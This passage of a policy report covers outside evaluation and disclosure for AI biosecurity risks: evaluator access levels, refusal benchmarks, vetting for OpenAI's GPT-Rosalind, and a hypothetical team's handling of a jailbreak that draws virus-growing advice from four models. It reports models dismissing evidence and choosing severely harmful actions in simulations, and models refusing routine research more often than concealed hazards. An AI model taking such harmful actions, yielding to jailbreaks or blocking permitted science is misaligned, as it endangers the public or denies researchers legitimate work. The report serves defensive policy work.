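The models' own behaviour contributed too. In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure. In September it withdrew much of that explanation, because its models had tended to dismiss evidence that their targets were real. In a simulated version of one exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about applying these figures to the real world, but they suggest that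 a site needs strong controls even if everyone working there is trustworthy.

### How far the lessons apply to biology

Cutting a model off from the internet removes most of the danger to outsiders in a cyber test, where the model itself can do the damage. In a biology test the model usually gives advice, which harms nobody until a person acts on it, and an isolated computer does not stop a tester from memorising an answer or photographing the screen. The safety of biology tests therefore depends more on the character of the people involved and on control of the transcripts. This difference will shrink if models start to operate laboratory equipment or order materials during tests.

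Biological leaks would also be harder to discover. Anthropic could search its transcripts for signs that a model had reached the internet, but copying a transcript may leave no trace in the developer's records. If biology evaluators report no leaks, that is weaker evidence of safety than a search of cyber transcripts that finds nothing.

The organisational failures apply more directly. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. The gap lasted eleven months even though the company controlled these people's access. Contractors are not external evaluators, and the missing filters do not prove that anyone obtained dangerous advice. Still, a routine check of which safeguards were running could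 have revealed the gap, and background checks would not have.

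## Tiered access: matching model versions to vetted researchers

Tiered access is a compromise that gives everyone some access to a model and a few vetted people more. The public might get a chatbot that refuses detailed questions about engineering viruses, while a verified virologist gets a version that answers them and an external evaluator gets a helpful-only model. Harmless tests, such as those for racial bias, stay open to anyone, while tests that could produce weapons advice need approval. The hard part is deciding what belongs in each tier and who can enter it.

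### Structured access

Tiered access builds on structured access, in which people use a model through an interface the developer controls. The model stays on the developer's servers, which lets the developer decide what each account may do, keep records and withdraw access. Charnock and colleagues cite proposals for structured access from 2022 onwards, including a 2023 report by Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager on the access outside researchers need.

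*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) applies the idea to cybersecurity. Filters would block requests for working attack code from most users, but not from authenticated security researchers. The developer would need filters that are hard to fool, and a way to identify trusted researchers and detect when their accounts are stolen. If either failed, attackers could get working attack code. The second kind of failure may already have happened. Vesti.bg, a Bulgarian news site relaying an April 2026 article in TIME, mentions reports that unauthorised people had gained access to Claude Mythos within weeks of its launch.

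### Three levels of evaluator access

Charnock and colleagues point out that "access" can mean three things: what an evaluator can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. The paper combines these into three access levels, AL1 to AL3:

| Level | What the evaluator can do | What the developer discloses | What the evaluator can detect | Main risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
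| AL1 | Question the model, including a helpful-only version and versions from different stages of training; read its reasoning; turn filters on or off | Outline of the training data and internal test results; details of the safeguards | Obvious weaknesses and a rough picture of dangerous abilities | Hazardous answers |
| AL2 | Also retrain the model on custom data, see the probabilities of possible words, and see how filters respond | Also how the developer ran its tests and configured the deployed system | Hidden abilities that retraining brings out; weak points in safeguards | Leaked ways past safeguards; clues to the model's design |
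| AL3 | Also inspect and change the model's internal workings, and examine the filters directly | Also a detailed breakdown of the training data, and full test reports and transcripts | Behaviour that conversation misses, including deliberate underperformance | Theft of design secrets and possibly of the weights |

They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for large jumps in capability, and AL3 when the decision to release a model depends on the result. They think developers can provide AL2 today. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model, so they base the benefits they expect from AL3 on research with open-weight models.

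One kind of access can partly make up for another. With word probabilities, an evaluator can reach a precise estimate from fewer samples, which helps when time is short. But even an evaluator with the full training data may miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input, unless they can look inside the model. Some disclosures place little burden on the developer. For example, OpenAI once confirmed to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results.

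The levels are a poor guide to how strictly developers should vet evaluators, because a helpful-only model appears at AL1. If vetting became stricter at each level, developers would vet a biology evaluator at AL1 less strictly than a bias researcher who needs AL2 access to measure word probabilities. They should base vetting on the hazard of the particular test and use the levels only to describe the depth of access it requires.

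### How long evaluators get

All three levels call for at least 20 business days, the benchmark in the EU's Code of Practice. The paper is inconsistent about AL1, though, because its text also says evaluators at that level have too little time to design or repeat tests.

Evaluators have often had much less time. Apollo Research and UK AISI got less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. SecureBio's access to GPT-5.5 in April 2026 covered only six weekdays. Charnock and colleagues think that evaluators with up to about three weeks of access can usually run existing tests but not design new ones or repeat those that failed.

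SecureBio also lacked the helpful-only version that AL1 includes. This mattered most in a test called ABLE, in which a model works through nine tasks in designing a protein that could have harmful uses. GPT-5.5 refused so often on most of the tasks that SecureBio found it hard to draw conclusions. In one task it refused in every run, but often went on to give part of the answer as a safer alternative. The testers also did not systematically check whether a determined user could get around the safeguards, which a longer test might have shown.

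Longer tests take more of the developer's time to supervise and can delay a release, and the model may change so much in the meantime that the results no longer apply to the released version. As of January, Charnock and colleagues had found no company that gave outside evaluators more than 20 business days. OpenAI's pilots with Transluce and Apollo run longer, for six weeks and four months respectively, but they are embedded assessments of agreed questions, not tests of a finished model before its launch.

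### Sorting questions as well as people

Vetting people is of limited use if a developer cannot decide which answers they should receive. SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark, short for Biological Targeted Information for Exclusion and Refusal, sorts biology questions into three sets:

| Set | Prompts | Typical subjects | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | Obtaining live dangerous pathogens; getting past checks on DNA orders | No ordinary user or researcher |
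| Biomedical DURC | 149 | Detailed methods for engineering viruses | Verified researchers |
| Related Biology | 144 | Harmless biology, and general questions about risky subjects | Everyone |

DURC stands for dual-use research of concern, which is legitimate research that someone could directly misuse to cause serious harm. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the 542 prompts, and each prompt needed consensus in three rounds of review. The prompts vary in tone, length and apparent expertise, so that a model cannot do well simply by refusing every prompt that contains an alarming word.

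SecureBio's summary says that models should refuse the first set for everyone, but the full *BioTIER* paper leaves open an exception for members of the biosecurity community. They could get access after further, in-depth vetting, to check what a model can still do once its developer has added protections. The scheme therefore has a third tier for evaluators who measure whether a model could help with a weapon, above the tiers for the public and for scientists who need help with experiments.

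SecureBio ran the benchmark on 52 models from 10 developers, released between 2022 and 2026. The least cautious model refused fewer than 10% of the prompts in the first two sets, and the most cautious refused almost all of them. Even the best open-weight model refused less than half. Almost every model answered nearly all the harmless prompts, and none answered fewer than 75%. The questions that cautious models wrongly refused were usually close to the boundary with dangerous material. This suggests that developers can make models safer without blocking much ordinary biology, as long as they draw the boundary carefully.

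Safeguards also changed while SecureBio was finishing the study. Over about three months, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals rose by almost 30% after Google added a filter, and it remained as helpful on harmless questions. GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 refused less than before, and Claude Opus 4.8 hardly changed. An evaluator's report on a model's safeguards can therefore be out of date within weeks.

The benchmark measures how models treat the general public, so it cannot show whether tiered access works. Its refusal score also combines catastrophic and dual-use prompts. A model that refused all 249 catastrophic prompts and answered all 149 dual-use ones would score 63%. Reflection's Beam scored 64.6%, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 66%. A model could get either score whether it refuses nearly all the catastrophic prompts or answers about a third of them. Developers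 should report the two sets separately and test a verified account alongside an ordinary one.

### The cost to ordinary science

Models handled legitimate research much worse on another benchmark. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) contains 61 routine tasks adapted from published studies and 46 fictional tasks that look like research but conceal a hazard. It tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it carry out tasks. These combinations refused 7% to 74% of the routine tasks and 1% to 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly all of them refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones.

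A standard statistic called Youden's J shows how bad this is. *RefusalBench* (2026), a study of 19 models, uses it because a model's refusal rate alone does not show whether it refuses the right requests. Applied to refusals, it is

J = share of dangerous requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

A perfect safeguard has a J of 1, and one that refuses at random has a J of about 0. GPT-5.6 Sol's BioTIER results give a J of 0.65. For nearly every combination in *BioSecBench-Refusal*, J would be negative, because the safeguards blocked legitimate work more often than the concealed hazards.

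Vocabulary seems to be the explanation. The routine tasks were full of words such as "pathogen", while the dangerous tasks were worded to avoid obvious warning signs. Most refusals came from filters that screen requests before the model processes them. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself refused only 4%. In a separate experiment, models judged whether to accept each task instead of carrying it out. GPT-5.5 and Grok then rejected 14.5% to 19.6% of the dangerous tasks, compared with 13% when asked to do the work. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* calls these estimates preliminary because the filters left few cases in which the model itself decided.

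LatchBio, which created the benchmark with American Wetware, sells software to biologists and so has an interest in showing that refusals hinder their work. The dangerous tasks were also designed to look harmless, which makes a low or negative J more likely. But this does not explain why models refused so many tasks based on published research.

The two benchmarks conflict less than they seem to. BioTIER's harmless set contains single questions, many of them general, whereas the routine tasks involve detailed work, some of it on pathogens that require high-security laboratories. Under BioTIER's rules, some of those tasks might belong in the tier for verified researchers, in which case refusing them to an anonymous user would be correct. The high refusal rates would then support creating a way to verify scientists rather than weakening safeguards for everyone. James Diggans of the DNA company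 Twist Bioscience told TIME that such refusals were frustrating but probably the right decision.

### GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind, a family of models for biology and drug discovery, shows how a trusted-access programme works. It began in April 2026 with business customers in the United States, and an update to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) opened it to eligible organisations worldwide on September 11. OpenAI trained the 5.5 version not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, although it should still refuse malicious requests that would help someone make a weapon. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes control over who gets access as the primary safeguard. The process is as follows:

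1. Someone with authority to represent an organisation applies, describes the research and proves their identity, including with a government ID.
2. OpenAI considers whether the research is legitimate and has a clear public benefit. It also looks for secure systems, controls against misuse by insiders, and a named person responsible for safety. For applicants outside government, it verifies the business and screens it for legal compliance.
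3. OpenAI assigns a tier. Discovery covers everyday scientific work under stricter monitoring, and Research includes the newest model. An organisation in Discovery needs a further review to move up.
4. The organisation accepts the terms and limits access to approved staff.
5. OpenAI monitors use with automated classifiers and sometimes with specialists. It can ask for an explanation, restrict access or revoke it.

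With the 5.5 version, OpenAI does not block risky answers while the model is writing them. This spares scientists the crude filters that LatchBio criticises, but OpenAI may discover misuse only after someone has received the answer. Revoking the account cannot take the answer back, so a mistake in vetting is more harmful than it would be with the ordinary chatbot.

Appeals are the weakest part of the access process. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* says that applicants with questions about a decision should follow the instructions in the decision notice or contact customer support. It mentions no independent reviewer and sets no deadline for an answer.

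A second programme lets vetted organisations use OpenAI's mainline models more fully for biology. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires them to report any misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours. They must also cover OpenAI's costs if a third party makes a claim over use that breaks the terms, and OpenAI can suspend them "in its sole discretion". These terms mostly protect OpenAI, rather than giving researchers the protection from the company that a safe harbor would.

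Both programmes are designed for scientists who use a model to study biology, not for people who study the model itself. The second programme's approved uses include biosecurity work, which might cover testing, but OpenAI does not mention tests of its own models. An evaluator's repeated requests for weapons advice would also look much like the misuse that OpenAI monitors for. A developer that wants outside tests needs to approve testing as a separate purpose and tell the staff who review alerts that it has done so.

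### Three applicants

Suppose that three people approach OpenAI under its rules of late November 2026.

A sociologist studying whether a chatbot takes women's pain less seriously than men's can buy an ordinary account and start the same day, because her questions are harmless. Vetting affects only what she pays. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* limits eligibility to faculty and postdoctoral researchers who have published within three years in the natural sciences, engineering, mathematics or computer science, so her work in sociology would not qualify her. She could apply for credits under a separate researcher programme, but OpenAI ties these to the applicant's institution, so she would have to apply again if she moved to another one. She would still have to follow the usage policy when using the credits.

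The second applicant is a virologist who runs a laboratory at an American university. She can apply through an academic plan, or through her university if it has its own agreement with OpenAI. Washington University's computing department, WashU IT, has announced such access for its researchers in a dedicated workspace. Once approved, she could get detailed help with legitimate but sensitive experiments. Her university may still have to decide whether she can use the model with her data, a delay that *After the Award* (2026) calls the "authorization gap". If she wanted to measure how dangerous the model is, she could not run large tests practically, because the academic plan does not let software send questions to the model automatically. The model should also refuse the most hazardous questions. For those she would need a separate agreement as an external evaluator, on terms that the developer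 sets.

The third is a self-employed security tester in a country where most people speak a language that is rare in training data. He suspects that the public chatbot's biology safeguards fail in that language. However skilled he is, he cannot join either biology programme, because both require an organisation. The safeguards he wants to test are on the public product, so he does not need GPT-Rosalind or a helpful-only model. He does need permission to try to break them and clear instructions on what to do with any dangerous answer he gets. His work could be valuable, because SecureBio's current prompts are in English and it lists other languages among its plans.

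Tiered access suits the virologist's research best. The sociologist hardly needs it, and it does not solve the tester's problem. A developer could help the tester by combining it with a safe harbor for the public model.

### Whom credentials exclude

Critics object that vetting by credentials favours rich institutions in rich countries. Steph Batalis, a researcher at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, told TIME that it is harder to define "legitimate" researchers outside American institutions, which raises questions of fairness. GPT-Rosalind's rules support the critics' objection. The programme was mainly for organisations in the United States for its first five months, and its academic plan still covers only American universities. A small public-health laboratory in a poor country may also lack the compliance department and the person in charge of insider threats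 that a large drug company already has, even if the laboratory's staff are just as trustworthy.

Some of these requirements are justified. A laboratory that leaves former employees' accounts open is a greater risk, wherever it is. But a famous employer is weak evidence of good intentions. Developers could reduce the unfairness by requiring evidence of identity, competence and security, and accepting several kinds of proof for each. Someone without a university post could offer references, supervised work or a record of responsibly reported flaws. Developers could also publish approval rates by country and type of institution, so that others can see how large the problem is.

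One proposed remedy is for an independent body to vet researchers and issue credentials that several developers would accept. Researchers would then go through one check instead of one for each company, and no single developer could exclude a critic by calling them unqualified. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* finds no binding system for verifying people who order DNA or use AI models, so one credential could perhaps serve both purposes. However, an impostor who fooled the vetting body could gain access through every participating company. If the body recognised only well-known universities, it would also shut out other researchers from all of those companies at once. It would need members from many countries and its own appeals process.

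Secure remote access addresses the cost of security more directly. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes government-funded "trusted research environments" for the most hazardous biological data, where approved researchers work on a protected system under continuous monitoring. The proposal concerns data for training AI, but a host could provide a model in the same way. A tester in Nairobi or Dhaka would log in, run the test on the host's system and leave the transcripts there, so their institution would not need an expensive secure system. The host would still have to verify the tester's identity.

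According to CFOtech US, qualified organisations without a business account can already use GPT-Rosalind in a workspace that OpenAI manages. This makes access easier for scientists, but an evaluator might not want the developer to see every test question, since the developer could train its next model to answer them. A university consortium or government institute could host the environment instead, or the parties could use a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that lets each side keep its information from the other. Charnock and colleagues consider enclaves promising but not ready for routine use at scale, because they are too inefficient for very large computations and still require all parties to be online at the same time.

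Subsidies can help with fees. In May 2026 OpenAI began to sponsor access to GPT-Rosalind for vetted developers of tools against pandemics, and it invites academics to apply. *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* (Buntz, 2026) describes Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and an international vaccine coalition as using the model in biodefence. These are all well-established organisations. To reach smaller groups, a subsidy would also have to pay for their security and staff time, and it would have to cover people who test models as well as people who build tools with them.

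## Coordinated disclosure and the handling of hazardous findings

A tester who gets past a public chatbot's biology safeguards has to decide what to do with the result. Tiered access gives no answer, but software security has worked on a similar problem for about three decades. In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells those who can fix it before telling the public:

1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the company that makes the software.
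2. The company triages the report, which means checking that the flaw is real and deciding how urgent it is.
3. The company develops a fix and distributes it.
4. The finder publishes the details once the fix is out or an agreed deadline has passed.

If several companies' products have the same flaw, the finder can ask a coordinator to contact them all. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University is a leading coordinator. A deadline for public disclosure gives a slow company a reason to hurry. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that disclosure by outsiders made companies release patches much faster.

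A hypothetical case shows how far this process fits AI. Three computer scientists at a university are testing whether chatbots refuse dangerous requests. They write a prompt that gets four models from four developers to answer a question about growing a dangerous virus in the laboratory. Three of the models are closed and one is open-weight. The answers are detailed, but nobody on the team knows enough virology to tell whether they are correct.

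### How AI flaws differ from software bugs

The team's prompt works on four developers' models and may work on others the team has not tried. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, say that a responsible researcher might want to warn a dozen organisations about such a flaw, and that filling in the forms could take a day or more. According to Longpre and colleagues, finders instead tend to tell nobody, email a single company, or post the flaw on social media so that no one else gets the credit.

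A developer may also be unable to fix a flaw completely. A software company can usually identify which versions of a program have a bug, but the same model may refuse a prompt one day and answer it the next. The developer can easily block the exact prompt, but a reworded one may still work, and blocking all similar prompts may also block harmless questions. Developers also update closed models without telling users, so a flaw can disappear before anyone else has confirmed it. The developer of an open-weight model can fix the next version but not the copies people have already downloaded.

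Many AI flaws have nothing to do with security. If the team had instead found that the four chatbots' responses treated women's pain as less serious than men's, it could have published at once without endangering anyone, but it would have had trouble finding someone to fix the problem. Many bug bounty programmes exclude bias and misinformation, and the staff who handle security reports know how to fix vulnerabilities but probably can't change how a model responds to patients.

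Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Only three allowed anonymous reports, and eight shared reports with other organisations. OpenAI's security form had 7 fields, while one run by the non-profit research organisation MITRE had 53. Many researchers did not know that some of these channels existed. The survey describes the forms and policies, so it does not show how often a report leads to a fix.

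### The three proposals of 2025

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a March 2025 paper with 34 authors, proposed a standard report form for researchers, broader disclosure programmes at AI companies, and a centre to coordinate between them. Researchers who use the form should also follow rules of engagement, which Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) lists as doing no harm to users, protecting privacy and reporting responsibly.

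Companies would accept reports about safety and trustworthiness as well as security, and would offer a safe harbor to researchers who followed the rules. They would also let people report anonymously and stay in contact while the company worked on a fix, which a plain email address does not support.

The Disclosure Coordination Center would send each report to everyone who could help. For a flaw like the team's, that might mean the four developers, the websites that host the open-weight model, companies that build products on any of the models, and government agencies. The public would learn of it after a delay.

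Longpre and Appel describe what the form asks for. The invented team could fill it in like this:

| Field | What the team writes |
|---|---|
| System | The name and version of each model, and how the team reached it |
| Time | The date and hour of each conversation |
| Description | A certain style of prompt makes the model answer laboratory questions that it should refuse |
| Steps to reproduce | The prompt, with a harmless question in place of the dangerous one |
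| Policy violated | The developer's ban on helping with biological weapons |
| Tags for setting priorities | Useful to an attacker; affects several developers |
| Frequency | How often the prompt worked, and in how many attempts |

For sensitive flaws, the centre would decide how long to delay publication and help with requests for more time. This is sensible for the prompt, but Longpre and Appel give no rule for content that stays dangerous after the flaw is fixed, such as the virology advice.

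FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting website built by some of the same researchers, implements the form. Its first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the site refuses the report and directs the user to the proper authorities, because even possessing the material can be a crime. The site has no equivalent opening question about weapons.

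The child-safety experts whom Longpre and colleagues consulted recommended sending the full evidence to a specialist authority and a report without the illegal material to everyone else. This is a better approach for biology, but no such authority yet exists for hazardous biology, so the hypothetical team must itself separate the hazardous material from what it can share more widely.

### What to record and what to delete

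The team has three things to separate: the wording that got past the safeguards, the dangerous question, and the answers. The developers need the wording but only the general subject of the question, and they can find the answers in their own records.

An outside research team that finds a prompt that gets models to answer a dangerous question should stop asking that question immediately. To measure how often the prompt works, the team can use questions that the models normally refuse even though textbooks answer them. A short program can record whether the model refused and discard the text. If the prompt works in 17 of 20 attempts, the success rate is 85%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 64% to 95%. That is precise enough to show a developer that the flaw is serious. The rate might be lower for dangerous questions, but the developer can measure that privately.

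Before deleting the three closed models' answers, the team can note the identifier of each conversation so that the developers can look it up in their own logs, which they keep at least for a while. The open-weight model ran on the team's own computer and left no log elsewhere, but the team can delete its answer at once because the model's developer can use the prompt to produce another.

If the team deletes everything on the first day, however, nobody independent can check whether the advice was any good. A developer could later say that the answers were harmless, and the team could not disprove it. The best compromise is to keep one encrypted copy of the closed models' answers on a computer with no network connection. Once the developers have found the conversations and a qualified biologist outside the companies has judged the advice, the team should destroy that copy, any backups and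 the chat histories in its accounts. It should then record who saw the answers and when it deleted them. If no biologist has agreed to review the advice within about a month, the team should delete the copy anyway, because three computer scientists are not well suited to safeguarding virology advice.

### Whom to tell

The team should tell all four developers on the same day, so that none learns of the flaw from a competitor's fix. It should give each developer the prompt, the success rate and the identifiers of the conversations with that developer's model. It should also tell each one that the prompt works on other companies' models, because that makes the report more urgent.

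The team can ask CERT/CC to warn the developers of models the team has not tested. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes how this would work. Reports arrive through VINCE, the center's platform for coordinating software vulnerabilities, and its experts review them with AI security specialists. If a report warrants it, they arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also give the flaw a number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Because the reviewers are security specialists, the team should send them the prompt and keep the virology out of the report.

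FLARE-AI can help the team write its report, and a user can download the finished document without the website storing it. But the site preselects recipients based on the user's description, and these may include public incident databases. FLARE-AI's designers intend such databases to get less detail than developers do, but the team should still untick them, because disclosing too much by mistake would be hard to reverse. The team should also contact the developers directly, since on July 1, 2026 the site was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations.

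The team should speak to its university's export-control office before anyone sends the model's answers. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, warns that AI companies can face civil and criminal penalties for sharing controlled information about weapons, so it is safer for them to say nothing. A university that emailed virology advice to a foreign developer might have a similar problem. Sending conversation identifiers instead of answers largely avoids it.

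### The deadline and what to publish

Suppose the team sets the usual 90-day deadline. Two of the closed developers block the prompt within three weeks, and the team retests it with harmless questions. Even if the prompt fails in all 20 attempts, it could still work up to about 14% of the time (the upper limit with 95% confidence). The team would need about 300 failures in a row to bring that limit below 1%. It should also test reworded versions, which often matters more than repeating the original.

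The third closed developer does not reply. In software security, the finder could now publish the full details, and deadlines work largely because of that threat. Here, publishing the prompt would give attackers a way to get weapons advice from a model that still has the flaw. The team can instead ask CERT/CC to contact the company and allow one extension if the company produces a plan. After that, the team can publish the company's name and the fact that the flaw remains, but not the prompt.

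Naming the company warns customers who would otherwise keep relying on a safeguard that does not work. It also reveals to attackers which model is weak, but they would still have to work out for themselves how to bypass the safeguard. The decision is harder if the model is unusually good at virology. The team should then ask a government institute to press the company privately before naming the company in public.

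The open-weight model should not delay publication for long, since anyone who downloads it can already remove its refusals.

The team's paper can then describe the general type of prompt, how many models it worked on, how often it worked with harmless questions, and how quickly each developer responded. The team should share the prompt's exact wording only with vetted researchers until reworded versions stop working on the closed models. The paper should never include the dangerous question or the answers. Other scientists would normally want to check these, so a statement from the biologist who saw the answers would make the paper more credible.

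### Biology bug bounties

The team might also hope for payment. OpenAI has run several bounties for jailbreaks that get dangerous biology advice out of its models, starting with the *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) for ChatGPT agent. The bounties reward a universal jailbreak, a single prompt that gets a model to answer every question on a fixed list.

| Announced | Model | Number of questions | Top reward |
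|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 10 | $25,000 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 5 | $25,000, later $50,000 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 onwards | A challenge that OpenAI sets in advance | $50,000 |

OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) also offered $10,000 to the first team to answer all ten questions with several prompts. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), the prompt had to work in a new conversation without setting off the company's moderation system. On July 9, OpenAI (2026) made the bounty a permanent private programme. It invites testers it already trusts and considers applications from others, who give their name, affiliation and experience. Anthropic has also run an invitation-only safety bounty through HackerOne.

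Everyone who takes part in OpenAI's programme signs a non-disclosure agreement. Under the GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 terms, it covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Confidentiality is reasonable for the prompts and essential for the answers, but because the terms also cover findings and communications, a tester who won the top prize apparently could not say so. When OpenAI announced in July that it was doubling the reward, it did not say whether anyone had earned it before. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the safeguards held against skilled attackers or failed repeatedly.

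Longpre has made a broader version of this complaint about private reporting, that flaws are emailed to the developer and are "never to be seen again". Cohen and Sherrets, in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, argue for a "default to disclosure" instead. Their company sells bounty programmes and would gain from more of them. Their default is too broad for dangerous answers, but it would work well for the results of a bounty. Without helping anyone make a weapon, OpenAI could publish how many people took part, how many universal jailbreaks they found and how long each repair took.

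The agreement creates a more immediate problem for the hypothetical team. If the team signs up with OpenAI and submits its prompt, the prompt may become confidential, and the team may be barred from warning the other three developers. It should warn them before it applies, or get written permission to warn them afterward. A bounty that pays $50,000 for a flaw in one company's model should not stop researchers from reporting the same flaw to other companies.

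### Reporting dangerous capabilities to the government

The developers can repair the safeguard that the prompt bypassed, but the model will still contain the knowledge needed to grow the virus. If that knowledge goes beyond what an attacker could easily find elsewhere, public-health officials and companies that make DNA to order also need to hear about it so they can prepare for the model's misuse.

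In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers and independent researchers report newly found capabilities to a coordinator inside the US government. The coordinator would pass the important reports to "defenders", the agencies and companies able to respond, and give them as much time as possible before the public found out. One of their examples is an open-source biological design tool that becomes meaningfully better at designing pathogens. No developer could withdraw the tool, but the government could follow its progress and gradually develop countermeasures.

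They also wanted AI companies to set up a clear way for independent researchers to report such capabilities. A related IAPS memo, *An Early Warning System For AI-Powered Threats To National Security*, recommended that Congress give the coordinating role to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, and require developers to report their capability test results.

The experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed often complained that nobody had defined a dangerous capability precisely enough. If the duty to report is vague, a cautious company might report so much that officials miss the important cases, while another might report nothing for fear that the law would not protect it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* adds that companies will share less with one another if doing so triggers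 a duty to report to a regulator. The Forum represents companies that would have to comply, but the concern is reasonable and supports a narrow, well-defined duty, which is roughly what the interviewed experts wanted.

The temporary US export restrictions on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gave companies another reason for caution. To comply with the June 12, 2026 order, Anthropic had to switch off both models for all its customers. Anthropic said in a statement, quoted by Willison (2026), that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. According to Hersman, Anthropic described the trigger as a narrow, non-universal jailbreak, and it restored access on June 30 after reaching an agreement with the government. Hersman does not say who found the jailbreak or how officials learned of it.

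If Anthropic's account is right, the episode was nearly the opposite of coordinated disclosure. The government acted on a flaw before the developer knew exactly what the flaw was, and customers lost two products for more than two weeks. A developer that expects this treatment has less reason to tell officials about the next jailbreak. Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, proposes an "AI Threat Fusion Center" in which companies and intelligence agencies would exchange classified information, starting with biological risks. Under the proposal, officials could not use what companies shared to punish them. That protection would encourage honest reports, but it needs an exception for a company that reports a serious danger and then does nothing about it.

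The hypothetical team should tell a government institute, such as UK AISI or its American counterpart, the same day it tells the developers. It should send only the general subject and the success rate, and offer to let one of the institute's biologists examine the encrypted copy. If the institute already knows that the model has this capability, the team can delete its copy sooner.

### Coordination bodies in 2026

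The Disclosure Coordination Center does not exist under that name, but several bodies do parts of its work:

| Body | What it does | What is public about hazardous biology findings |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Reviews reports and contacts affected companies | Carnegie Mellon University describes the process but no biology case |
| FLARE-AI | Produces a standard report and, as of July 2026, sends it to a few organisations | The launch announcement describes a demonstration and no biology case |
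| Frontier Model Forum | Lets six member companies share flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | Biology is within its scope, but it names no particular finding |

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, probably has the most experience with hazardous material. Its *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and used the arrangement to develop resources against biological misuse of dual-use prompts. In May 2026 the Forum said that the sharing had led to concrete safety improvements, but it gave no examples that an outsider could check. Independent researchers cannot take part. The hypothetical team could ask a member company to pass on its warning, but this would not reach developers outside the group, such as xAI or DeepSeek.

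*AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, an article from the law firm Wiley, explains that the US government's GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse checks "AI-enabled vulnerability reporting" and removes duplicates, which helps the US cybersecurity agency CISA handle a large number of reports. The clearinghouse does not replace existing disclosure programmes. Nothing in the article's description suggests that it could judge virology advice, so it is less relevant here than its connection to AI implies.

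None of these bodies has publicly described receiving a hazardous biological finding from an independent researcher and getting the problem fixed. The closest precedent is still Microsoft's ten-month project on DNA screening, which had the resources of a very large company. The bodies may have handled other cases that stayed secret for good reasons.

Developers and coordinators could test how well they would handle a hazardous finding by running a rehearsal. A coordinator could give a university team a prompt that gets several models to reveal a harmless code word they have been told to protect, and ask the team to report it as if it produced weapons advice. The coordinator could then measure how long the warning took to reach each developer, how many people saw the code word, and whether anyone sent it to a public database by mistake.

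## Dual-use research oversight as a model for biological evaluations

American biologists have worked under rules for dual-use research of concern (DURC) that start when a scientist proposes an experiment, whereas coordinated disclosure starts after a tester has found something dangerous. The DURC rules took shape during a dispute over two papers on bird flu.

### The bird-flu papers

In 2011 two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) altered the H5N1 bird-flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. H5N1 rarely infected people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. The scientists wanted to know whether the virus could cause a pandemic. Critics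 feared that someone could use the teams' papers to start a pandemic.

The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review the papers. In December 2011 the board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the main conclusions without the details that would let a reader repeat the work. Flu researchers and health officials with a good reason to see those details would get them privately.

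Nobody managed to set up the private channel. Officials would have had to decide which people in many countries qualified, and how to stop them from passing the details on. Export-control and freedom-of-information laws made the task harder. Countries where H5N1 was circulating also had a strong claim to the findings, since they needed to recognise dangerous changes in the virus. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

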